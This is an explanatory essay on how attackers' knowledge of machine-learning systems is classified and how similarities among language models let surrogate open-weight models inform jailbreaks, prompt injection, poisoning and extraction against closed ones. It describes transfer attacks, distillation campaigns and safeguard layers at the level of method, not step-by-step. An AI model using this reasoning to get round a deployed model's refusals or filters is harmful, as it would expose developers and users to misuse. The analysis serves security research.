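# How similarities between AI models inform attacks on closed ones

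## How attacker knowledge is classified

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. Early targets were spam filters, malware detectors and fingerprint readers, and the field now also covers large language models. These are programs that learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and companies turn them into assistants like ChatGPT or Claude. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. Others release closed models, keeping the weights secret and letting outsiders reach the model only through a website or a programming interface.

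How much secrecy hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker can find out or guess by other means. Security researchers therefore classify attackers by what they know. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows everything about the target, one with limited knowledge knows some of its components, and one with zero knowledge sees only its responses. Closed language models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Their developers build them from much the same ingredients, so an outsider can infer a good deal about one without sending it a message. It is not obvious that such an outsider still counts as having limited knowledge.

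### The four components

Until the early 2010s, most work on attacking classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) treated the attacker's knowledge loosely, one application at a time. Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, computer scientists at the University of Cagliari, proposed a list of components instead in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which first came out in 2013. The list had five entries. In a later survey, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, condensed it to four symbols:

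$$\theta = (D, X, f, w)$$

$D$ is the training data. $X$ is the input representation, meaning the features into which the system converts an email, an image or a file before it decides anything. $f$ is the learning algorithm, together with the objective that training minimises, and $w$ stands for the trained parameters. The entry that dropped out was feedback, the answers that the target returns to inputs of the attacker's choosing. An attacker may know a component exactly, have an estimate of it, or not know it at all. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat{D}$ is data that the attacker has gathered as a substitute for $D$. The levels then look like this:

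- Perfect knowledge, $(D, X, f, w)$. Few real attackers are in this position. Researchers simulate it because it gives the worst case, an upper limit on the damage.
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data, $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$. The attacker knows how the target represents its inputs and what kind of algorithm it uses, collects data from a similar source, and trains a copy on it.
- Limited knowledge with surrogate learners, $(\hat{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. The attacker does not know the algorithm either and trains some other kind of model in its place.
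- Zero knowledge, $(\hat{D}, \hat{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$.

The last line, for zero knowledge, contains four estimates and no blanks, a choice Biggio and Roli defend at some length. Anyone who attacks a classifier knows what task it performs, and so has a rough idea of its training data. For example, a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some notion of which changes to an input could affect the result. Adding code that never runs will not fool a malware detector that watches how a program behaves. The scheme therefore treats even "zero" knowledge as a matter of degree.

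Papers also define the surrogate-learner case differently. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, write it as $(D, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$. They leave the hat off $D$ because their attacker has the actual training data, which may be public, and lacks only the algorithm. The same label can therefore refer to an attacker who has the training data or to one who has only a substitute for it.

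### A spam filter as an example

Consider a filter that represents each email as a list of words, with a 1 for every word that occurs in the message and a 0 for every word that does not. That list is $X$. The developer collects emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail ($D$) and chooses a linear classifier ($f$). Training produces one weight per word, plus an offset ($w$). For each new email the filter computes

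$$g(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + w_0$$

and lets the message through if the result is below zero. Words typical of spam have positive weights and words typical of ordinary correspondence have negative ones.

An attacker with perfect knowledge of a spam filter can see which words most affect its decisions and change only those. Biggio, Fumera and Roli remark that the training data and the filter's answers to trial messages give this attacker no additional information, because the attacker already knows the filter's weights. They simulated the attack on eight filters, built from two algorithms and four vocabulary sizes, which they had trained on 10,000 emails from a public corpus and tested on the next 10,000. Once the attacker could add or disguise 30 to 50 words per message, depending on the filter, all the spam in the test set got through. The filters did about equally well on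 ordinary mail, but their performance fell at very different rates under attack, so a filter's accuracy was a poor guide to its security.

An attacker who lacks the training data $D$ and the weights $w$, but knows that the filter counts words and adds up their weights, can collect spam and legitimate mail from another source, train a substitute filter on it, and develop attacks against that. If the attacker also doesn't know whether the real filter is linear, the substitute may be a different kind of model. This is the surrogate-learner case. A spammer who knows only that a spam filter exists can still guess that the word "cheap" makes a message look like spam, and misspell it.

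Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing $D$ and $w$ in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, another paper from 2013, which tested detectors of malicious PDF files. They trained the detectors on 500 files and gave the attacker 100 others to build a stand-in from. With perfect knowledge, five to ten changes to a file were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. With the stand-in, the attacks succeeded only slightly less often. In the main runs the attacker labelled the 100 files by querying the target detector, but the files' true labels gave similar results, so the attacker hardly needed to query the target.

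The conditions favored the attacker, though. The 100 files came from the same collection as the training files, so the estimate of $D$ was about as good as possible, and the attacker also knew the representation and the type of classifier.

### Surrogates, transfer and the timing of attacks

The stand-in in the PDF experiment is a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect fully and uses in place of the target. An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and succeeds against another. Biggio and Roli regard that 2013 study as the first to show transfer, at least when the surrogate is the same type of model as the target but is trained on different data.

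An attack that transfers between two models does not necessarily show that they are alike. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) finds that two main factors contribute to transfer, the vulnerability of the target and the complexity of the surrogate. A vulnerable target will fall to attacks from many surrogates, including ones that resemble it very little.

An attacker can also make the surrogate resemble the target on purpose, by sending the target inputs and training the surrogate on the answers. With language models this is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely use distillation to make small models out of large ones. Its hostile use falls under what NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls model extraction in its taxonomy of attacks. According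 to the work that NIST reviews, recovering the exact target from queries is impossible, and even making a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. But NIST points out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since an attacker who learns the architecture and weights can use stronger methods that depend on them. A partial copy may be enough for these further attacks.

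Attacks also differ in timing. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model, as in the spam and PDF examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In one real case that NIST lists, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier and get later messages past it. For language models, the counterparts of evasion are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a kind of request its developer trained it to refuse. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

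The most useful components differ between evasion and poisoning. An evasion attacker would most like to know the trained parameters $w$, but a poisoner has to act before $w$ exists and so must predict the result of training. Muñoz-González and colleagues write poisoning as two nested problems. The inner problem trains a surrogate on the substitute data $\hat{D}$ plus the planted samples, and the outer problem searches for the planted samples that most harm the surrogate's performance on clean data. The attack's success therefore depends on how closely $\hat{D}$ and $\hat{f}$ match the target's $D$ and $f$.

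### The same components in a closed language model

The scheme carries over to language models without much strain, except in the last row of the table.

| Component | Spam filter | Closed language model |
|---|---|---|
| $D$, training data | Emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail | Web text and other writing, plus example dialogues and judgements of answers |
| $X$, input representation | List of words | Tokeniser, which splits text into numbered fragments |
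| $f$, learning algorithm | Linear classifier and its objective | Network architecture, training objective and post-training recipe |
| $w$, trained parameters | One weight per word and an offset | Billions of weights |
| No symbol in the scheme | None | System prompt and separate filters |

Pretraining on web text produces a model that continues whatever text it is given. Post-training is the set of stages that turn this text predictor into an assistant. It includes preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that human or automated judges rated higher, and refusal training, which teaches it to turn down certain requests. In the classical scheme, post-training falls partly under $D$ and partly under $f$, and it complicates both. An outsider may have a fair idea of the web text used in pretraining but know almost nothing about the examples that taught the model to refuse,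 even though jailbreaks target those refusals.

Biggio and Roli note that an attacker on an image classifier knows the input features, $X$, because they are the pixels. This is nearly as true of a closed model, even where the developer keeps the tokeniser private, because users type ordinary text.

$\hat{w}$ differs from the other terms because it is a substitute for the closed model's weights, not a number-by-number estimate of them. The attacker uses the weights of some other model, perhaps of another size and architecture. Muñoz-González and colleagues already allow for this when they note that the surrogate's parameters may belong to a different vector space from the target's. The substitute is useful only to the extent that the two models fail on the same inputs.

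The classical scheme omitted the last row because a spam filter was the whole system. In a language model service, the company usually places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's text, and separate programs may screen inputs and outputs. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025), a survey of prompt security, groups all of these as guardrails. In the table of attackers in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), an ordinary user may know the public model family but not the hidden prompts or the weights. These two secrets are independent. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would have $w$ but might still know nothing about the filter in front of it, so knowing the model perfectly does not mean knowing the whole service.

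Recent papers mostly speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, which Biggio and Roli treat as other names for perfect, limited and zero knowledge. Recent usage is looser. NIST's grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data distributed like the training data. *SoK* (2025) defines the grey-box attacker as one who receives limited signals from the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to words. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the grey-box attacker knows the base model, the fine-tuning method and the size of the dataset, and also holds an auxiliary dataset, which is a form of surrogate data. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts access to logs and documentation as grey-box. The black-box attacker in *SoK* (2026), a different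 survey, on jailbreaks, can reach only the model's interface but "may use surrogate models". Someone with a paid account and a downloaded open-weight model is thus a black-box attacker for some authors and a grey-box attacker for others. Some of these definitions are based on access and others on prior knowledge, and similarity between models affects only the knowledge.

In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and others warned against security through obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only while some secret does. They noted that evaluators therefore often assume the attacker knows at least the learning algorithm and the feature representation. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences for language models, uses it to justify assuming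 that the attacker knows the system's design. The principle is a rule for testing defences and doesn't establish what attackers actually know.

### A yardstick for inferred knowledge

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated rule of judgement. By itself it cannot show what inferred knowledge is worth. If attacks developed on a surrogate work 40 per cent of the time, that is a great deal when attackers without a surrogate manage 5 per cent, and next to nothing when they manage 38. A home-made measure, not taken from the literature on attacks, puts the three relevant rates together:

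$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{S_{\text{inferred}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{weights}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

$S_{\text{none}}$ is the success rate of attackers who use no surrogate and no inference from other models, $S_{\text{inferred}}$ is the rate for attackers who use either, and $S_{\text{weights}}$ is the rate for attackers who have the target's own weights. All three must be measured on the same target, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. With invented rates of 10, 40 and 70 per cent, the gap closed is 30/60, or one half. A value of 0 means that inference did not raise the attacker's success rate, and a value of 1 means that keeping the weights secret gave no protection. In the PDF experiment, the value would be close to 1 if the success rate of unmodified files were used as $S_{\text{none}}$.

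The gap-closed measure takes its form from the "performance gap recovered", a ratio Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 in research on training strong models with weak supervision. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives its formula. Users of the ratio have found two weaknesses, and the gap-closed measure inherits both. First, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the ratio is invalid when the floor lies above the ceiling. For attacks, it also fails when plain querying succeeds as often as an attack with the weights, because the denominator is then zero. Second, a narrow gap is noisy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that moving from 500 test problems to 5,000 shifted the floor from 11.4 to 9.34 and the ceiling from 19.6 to 20.12. Together, these small shifts widened the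 gap by almost a third.

The ceiling is also only as high as the best attack that anyone has tried. Biggio and Roli describe how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear PDF detector in 2013 with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. The attack succeeded on 0.025 per cent of malicious files, so they concluded that the detector was robust. They later showed that it was not, using an attack designed for nonlinear detectors. If someone had computed the gap closed in the meantime, the low ceiling would have made a surrogate look better than it was.

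Outsiders can measure $S_{\text{none}}$ and $S_{\text{inferred}}$ for a closed model by using the service, but they cannot compute the ratio, because measuring $S_{\text{weights}}$ requires the weights, which only the developer has. Since no success rate exceeds 100 per cent, the ratio is at least $(S_{\text{inferred}} - S_{\text{none}})/(1 - S_{\text{none}})$ whenever the surrogate helps at all. With the invented rates above, this lower bound is one third. Outsiders can also compute the full ratio for an open-weight model by running the surrogate attack without using the weights, then using them to measure $S_{\text{weights}}$. The result carries over to a closed model only if the two models respond alike to attack and the closed one has no filters or hidden instructions that the test leaves out.

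## The view that shared ingredients make closed models partly known

Someone who attacks a closed model has to estimate its training data, input representation, learning algorithm and weights. Some researchers think that outsiders can already estimate most of these well by reading what companies and academics publish. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) put this most directly in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They describe a "deceptively narrow technical stack" beneath the many models on offer, made up of overlapping pretraining data, near-identical architectures, shared post-training recipes and, more recently, distillation.

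In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses "generative substrate" for everything upstream of a model that shapes its errors, and treats sharing it as a matter of degree. Two models from rival companies may have learned from much the same web pages and still differ in their base weights and safety training. A customer who switches vendors to escape one model's blind spots gets a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but usually similar data.

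How much an outsider can establish varies by component:

| Component | Documented | Inferred | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Common Crawl and filtered versions of it | Closed models learn from much of the same web text | The exact mix, the filters, private and licensed text |
| Input representation | Some companies' tokenisers | The rest work in a similar way | Little that an attacker needs |
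| Architecture | Designs of open-weight models | Closed models are transformers of the same general kind | Size and unpublished changes |
| Post-training | Outline of the recipe, some preference data | Closed developers go through similar stages | The examples that teach refusal |
| Outputs of other models | A few admitted cases | Many alleged cases | Their share in any closed model's training data |
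| Weights | Nothing | Behaviour close to that of open-weight models | The numbers themselves |

### Data, tokenisers and designs

Common Crawl is a non-profit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that a filtered version of Common Crawl supplied 60 per cent of the text it sampled to train GPT-3. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the make-up of the dataset and the model's size, architecture and training method. Anthropic and Google also describe the training data of their closed models only in general terms.

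The overlap in training text between today's closed models is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, because there is only one public web to learn from. An outsider can also get a substitute of similar size. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, roughly as much text as Meta reported using for its Llama 3 models that year. The estimate is less reliable for how companies select their text, since each one filters the web by its own rules and adds text it has bought or commissioned. Ghanem lists two ways to measure the overlap. Developers could disclose it, or researchers could plant recognisable material in public sources and check which models pick it up.

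Tokenisers are easier to examine. OpenAI distributes its own as free software, so users can see how it will split a message before they send it.

The architectures of open-weight models are well documented and similar to each other. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, all from late 2024 or 2025, are transformers, and each has a "mixture of experts" version, in which only part of the network works on each token. All four encode word order by the same method. They differ mostly in details, such as how they save memory when looking back over earlier text, and Kimi K2 largely follows the DeepSeek-V3 design. gpt-oss is the most informative about closed models, because OpenAI also sells closed models and said that it used techniques from them to train gpt-oss. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely gpt-oss resembles those models.

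The public outline of post-training has stayed the same since OpenAI described it in 2022. Developers train a model on example answers that people wrote, then do preference training on people's rankings of competing answers. Anthropic released a set of such rankings, some of them about harmful requests, also in 2022. But outsiders don't have a closed model's refusal examples or the instructions its developer gave to the people and programs judging its answers. Of the gaps in what outsiders know, this one most weakens the view that closed models are already known, because jailbreaks target refusals.

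### Training on other models' outputs

If one company trains its model on the output of another company's model, the two models share more than training data from the web. Some cases are documented. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into versions of Qwen and Llama, which other companies had built.

Training on a rival's model without permission is harder to establish. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), OpenAI describes an effort,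 first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that users do not normally see. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI traced a core group of the accounts involved to people linked to Moonshot, which had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The article also relays a report that new Kimi and DeepSeek models relied heavily on outputs of GPT-6 Astra, but that report rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

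Model outputs may also pass from Chinese companies to American ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a claim by the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 among other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If that claim and Anthropic's accusation are both true, some of Claude's traits could have reached Inkling through Kimi without either American company intending it.

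Companies can limit this leakage. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies measured these results themselves, and neither company's measures can retrieve data that has already leaked.

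Distillation is useful to an attacker when the student is open-weight and the teacher is closed, because the attacker can inspect the student in full. But OpenAI has complained that a student can pick up the teacher's skills without its safeguards. If so, studying the student may tell an attacker much about the teacher's capabilities but little about what it refuses.

### Shared mistakes

Several studies have looked at whether models built from similar ingredients behave similarly, mostly by checking whether they give the same wrong answers.

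*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Counting only these questions excludes agreement that arises because both models are right. The paper uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance.

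Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to find which features of a model pair were associated with higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Agreement also rose with accuracy. The Helm regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60 per cent of shared errors, and on about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The Helm results are relevant to closed models because many of the models on Helm are closed, while those on the Hugging Face leaderboard are open-weight.

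In one unusual case on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. Agreement that close suggests a common origin, but similar outputs alone do not establish that one company trained its model on another's outputs, as IBTimes UK noted about the dispute over GPT-6 Astra.

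Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure that also takes into account how confident each model was. It starts from the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. Then it subtracts $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and rescales:

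$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one a probability of 0.8 on average. Unrelated models would agree on the right option with probability 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.013, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.72, then $\kappa_p$ is about 0.19. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than expected from their accuracy.

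Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction training, a form of post-training, which suggests that post-training makes models more similar. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that replacing the transformer with Mamba, a different architecture, may not be enough to make models more diverse. They make no claim about causes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer excludes the most obviously related models, but not models related through distillation between companies.

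These figures probably overstate how much of the similarity comes from shared ingredients. The chance baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers choose wrong options to look plausible, and people who have never met also fall for the same ones. When an answer key is mistaken, the better models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong together, which could explain part of the rise in similarity with accuracy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a more serious problem of this kind. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping data, preference training and architecture as possible explanations. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered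 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors. The study also found signs that the answers to some questions had been in the training data.

Similarities in the code that models write are more relevant to security. Ghanem cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs contained vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Shared security flaws are the kind of evidence the view needs, but these flaws are in the programs. An attack on the models themselves has to exploit flaws in how they respond.

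### Do models converge on one internal picture?

Models might make similar mistakes because they work in similar ways inside. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when their developers use different data and objectives. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and large models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

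A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and their positions need not correspond, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together rather than the numbers themselves. For each input, they find the $k$ nearest inputs in network A and the $k$ nearest in network B, then calculate the share of neighbours the two networks have in common. Averaging over all inputs gives a score between 0 and 1.

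Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using photographs of places, and found that models which did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than models which did badly. They then gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods (the items it represents as most similar to each other) matched those of the vision models. The researchers suggest three causes: a network that must solve more tasks has fewer ways of solving them all, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

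If the strong version is right, it hardly matters which ingredients models share, because even models with different data and designs would end up alike, and the most capable models would be the easiest to guess. This similarity might even help outsiders guess a closed model's weights. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks with the same architecture often end up with nearly equivalent weights once their internal units are matched up, so much so that researchers can merge networks trained separately. An outsider who does not know a closed model's exact architecture cannot use this directly.

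The match between language and vision models was weak, though. It was higher for more capable models but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. Two language models have much more in common than a language model and a vision model, so the low score is little evidence of how closely two language models match.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The usual similarity scores rise with network size, even between unrelated networks, for two reasons. First, measures that compare the overall layout of two representations pick up chance similarity, which grows with the number of values in each representation relative to the number of inputs tested. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and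 report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and recompute the score many times. They count as similarity only the part of the original score that exceeds what shuffling produces. After this correction, the convergence in overall layout largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Neighbour scores are less vulnerable to the problem because chance agreement is only $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs.

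The remaining, narrower claim is that networks come to represent the same things as alike, and this is still debated too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of local and overall measures change both the scale of the structure and the kind of property compared. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the representations are supposed to converge to. Huh and colleagues also used ordinary photographs and captions as inputs. Two models can both represent a dog as similar to a wolf and still react differently to an input designed to mislead one of them.

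### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who hold that closed models are already partly known often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, required that a cipher stay secure even if the enemy learned its design, so that only the key had to be secret. His reasoning was practical. Many people must know how a cipher works in order to use it, and an army that loses one cipher machine cannot easily replace all the others. A key is short, known to few people, and quick to change. Modern encryption follows the same rule, using published algorithms that anyone may study.

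In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) repeat the warning of Biggio, Corona and others against security through obscurity, which relies on keeping a system's design secret, not just its key. For a language model, the design is most naturally the data, tokeniser, architecture and training recipe, and the key is the weights.

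The comparison between weights and a cipher key is imperfect, and the difference strengthens the case that closed models are partly known. A good cipher key is random, so someone who has the cipher and a different key learns nothing about the messages. Weights come out of training, and a second model trained on similar data with a similar recipe will have different numbers but may behave in much the same way, and attackers exploit behaviour. In the experiment on malicious PDF files, an attacker using a detector trained on substitute files could find attacks almost as well as one using the real detector.

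A leaked or guessed key is also easy to replace, but retraining a large model takes months and a lot of money, and the new version might have the same weaknesses. The filters and hidden instructions around a model are more like a key, since the company can change them within a day.

Under the principle, a designer should not depend on secrecy, but a secret that only slows attackers down can still be worth keeping.

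### The argument and its untested step

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers build closed models from ingredients that are mostly public, or much like the ingredients of open-weight models.
2. An outsider can therefore obtain a surrogate built from similar ingredients, often simply by downloading one.
3. Models built from similar ingredients have similar weaknesses.
4. An attack that works on the surrogate will therefore often work on the closed model.
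5. So keeping the weights secret hides little of what an attacker needs.

Public documents support the first two steps fairly well, except for refusal training. The third step needs experiments. The studies of correlated errors show that models tend to choose the same wrong answers in an exam. But a jailbreak works when a model fails to withhold a dangerous answer it knows, which those studies did not test.

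Ghanem gives a formula, from older work on software reliability, that shows what an experiment would have to find. Ghanem uses it for a program that writes code and another that checks it, but it applies equally to a surrogate and a target. Let $a_s(x)$ and $a_t(x)$ be the probabilities that an attack $x$ succeeds against the surrogate and against the target. Then, over a collection of attacks,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \overline{a_s}\,\overline{a_t} + \mathrm{Cov}(a_s, a_t)$$

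where the bars mark averages. Suppose that 30 per cent of the attacks work on each model. If the covariance is zero, 9 per cent work on both, and an attacker who keeps only the attacks that beat the surrogate will succeed against the target 30 per cent of the time, the same as with attacks picked at random. The surrogate has been useless. If 21 per cent work on both, the selected attacks succeed 70 per cent of the time.

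A positive covariance would be enough for the attacker, but it would not prove that the shared ingredients caused it. In an experiment that Ghanem recounts, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, some attacks may work on every language model just because it is difficult to refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. To support the third step, researchers would have to show that surrogates that share more ingredients with a target are better guides to it than surrogates that share fewer with the same target. They would also have to account for the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, the two factors that Demontis and colleagues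 identified.

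## Two rival views: a guess is not knowledge, and no knowledge is needed

According to the argument from shared ingredients, keeping a model's weights secret hides little from an attacker. People can reject this for two incompatible reasons. On the limited-knowledge view, whatever an outsider infers about a closed model is still an estimate, and the classical scheme already covers attackers who work from estimates. On the common-task view, an attacker doesn't need the estimate, because all assistants do the same job of following instructions in human language, and an attack that exploits that job will work on any of them.

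### The argument from definitions

In contrast to the limited-knowledge view, *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) holds that the distinction between full-knowledge and black-box attacks becomes "far less relevant" once an attacker has a surrogate model. But Biggio and Roli already give their limited-knowledge attacker a surrogate, trained on data "from a similar source". Someone who downloads an open-weight model to stand in for a closed one fits this description well, except that another company collected the data and trained the model. On this reading, similarity between models puts more attackers in the limited-knowledge class but doesn't remove the distinction between the classes.

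The zero-knowledge class shrinks, and Biggio and Roli already treated zero knowledge as a matter of degree. Hardly any attacker has zero knowledge of a chat assistant, since anyone who has used one knows its task, and companies have published outlines of how they train them.

*SoK* (2023), a third survey with that title, by Fnu Suya, Anshuman Suri and others, classifies 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in a way that allows for inferred knowledge. It groups them by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much each answer reveals, how much data the attacker has, and whether those data overlap completely, partially or not at all with the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider no overlap closest to real commercial services such as GPT-4, because those services keep their training data secret. Partial overlap describes targets trained partly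 on public datasets.

GPT-4 seems to belong one step higher, under partial overlap, because closed models probably share a lot of web text with open ones. Secrecy about training data stops outsiders from measuring the overlap but does not reduce it. An attacker can download a model whose training data resembled the target's and benefit from the resemblance without holding any of the data. In their survey, Suya and colleagues classify such an attack according to that resemblance.

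The argument from definitions is right about what the words mean, but it proves little. "Limited knowledge" covers both an attacker who lacks only the exact weights and one who has a vague idea of the training data, so the term would still apply after almost any discovery. A company that keeps its weights secret wants to know how much an attacker loses by working from estimates. The limited-knowledge view therefore needs evidence that the estimates are poor or that using them takes a lot of resources.

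### How good a guess can be

In the 2013 experiment on malicious PDF files, the attacker lost little by using a stand-in detector, but both the conditions and the file type favored the attacker. Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019) explain in *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* that PDF files became the most studied kind of infected document partly because adding material to them is so easy.

The 2013 paper also explains where a surrogate goes wrong. The attack altered a malicious file step by step to make the surrogate rate it as more harmless. Sometimes the search ended at a file unlike anything in the data. Few training examples had shaped how the surrogate or the real detector responded to such a file, so the attacker, as Biggio and colleagues put it, "cannot be confident" that it would get past the real one. They added a term that kept the search near known legitimate files, where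 the surrogate was more reliable, but this required more changes to each file. If language models behave the same way, a surrogate will be less reliable for strange requests than for ordinary ones, and many jailbreaks are strange.

Work on other systems confirms that the quality of the guess matters. Suya and colleagues report that attackers whose data partly overlap with the target's do better than attackers with no overlap. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran and colleagues, 2024) studied attempts to copy a model by querying it, and found that having data from the target's distribution mattered more than any other factor, including the method of choosing queries. Both results also support the shared-ingredients view, because they show that resemblance helps attackers. They count against it only if a downloaded language model turns out to resemble a closed one poorly.

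More knowledge doesn't automatically make a better attack, though, because there can be information that nobody yet knows how to use. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to a service that returns its top label with a confidence score. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the adapted attack beat the previous best method for that setting but mostly lost to an older attack that used only the label.

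A guess about a model also leaves out the filters and system prompt around it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers face whole systems, often with parts that don't use machine learning. (An attacker with the weights can compute gradients to find which way to change an input.) The paper describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that an attacker must get past. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few events reach.

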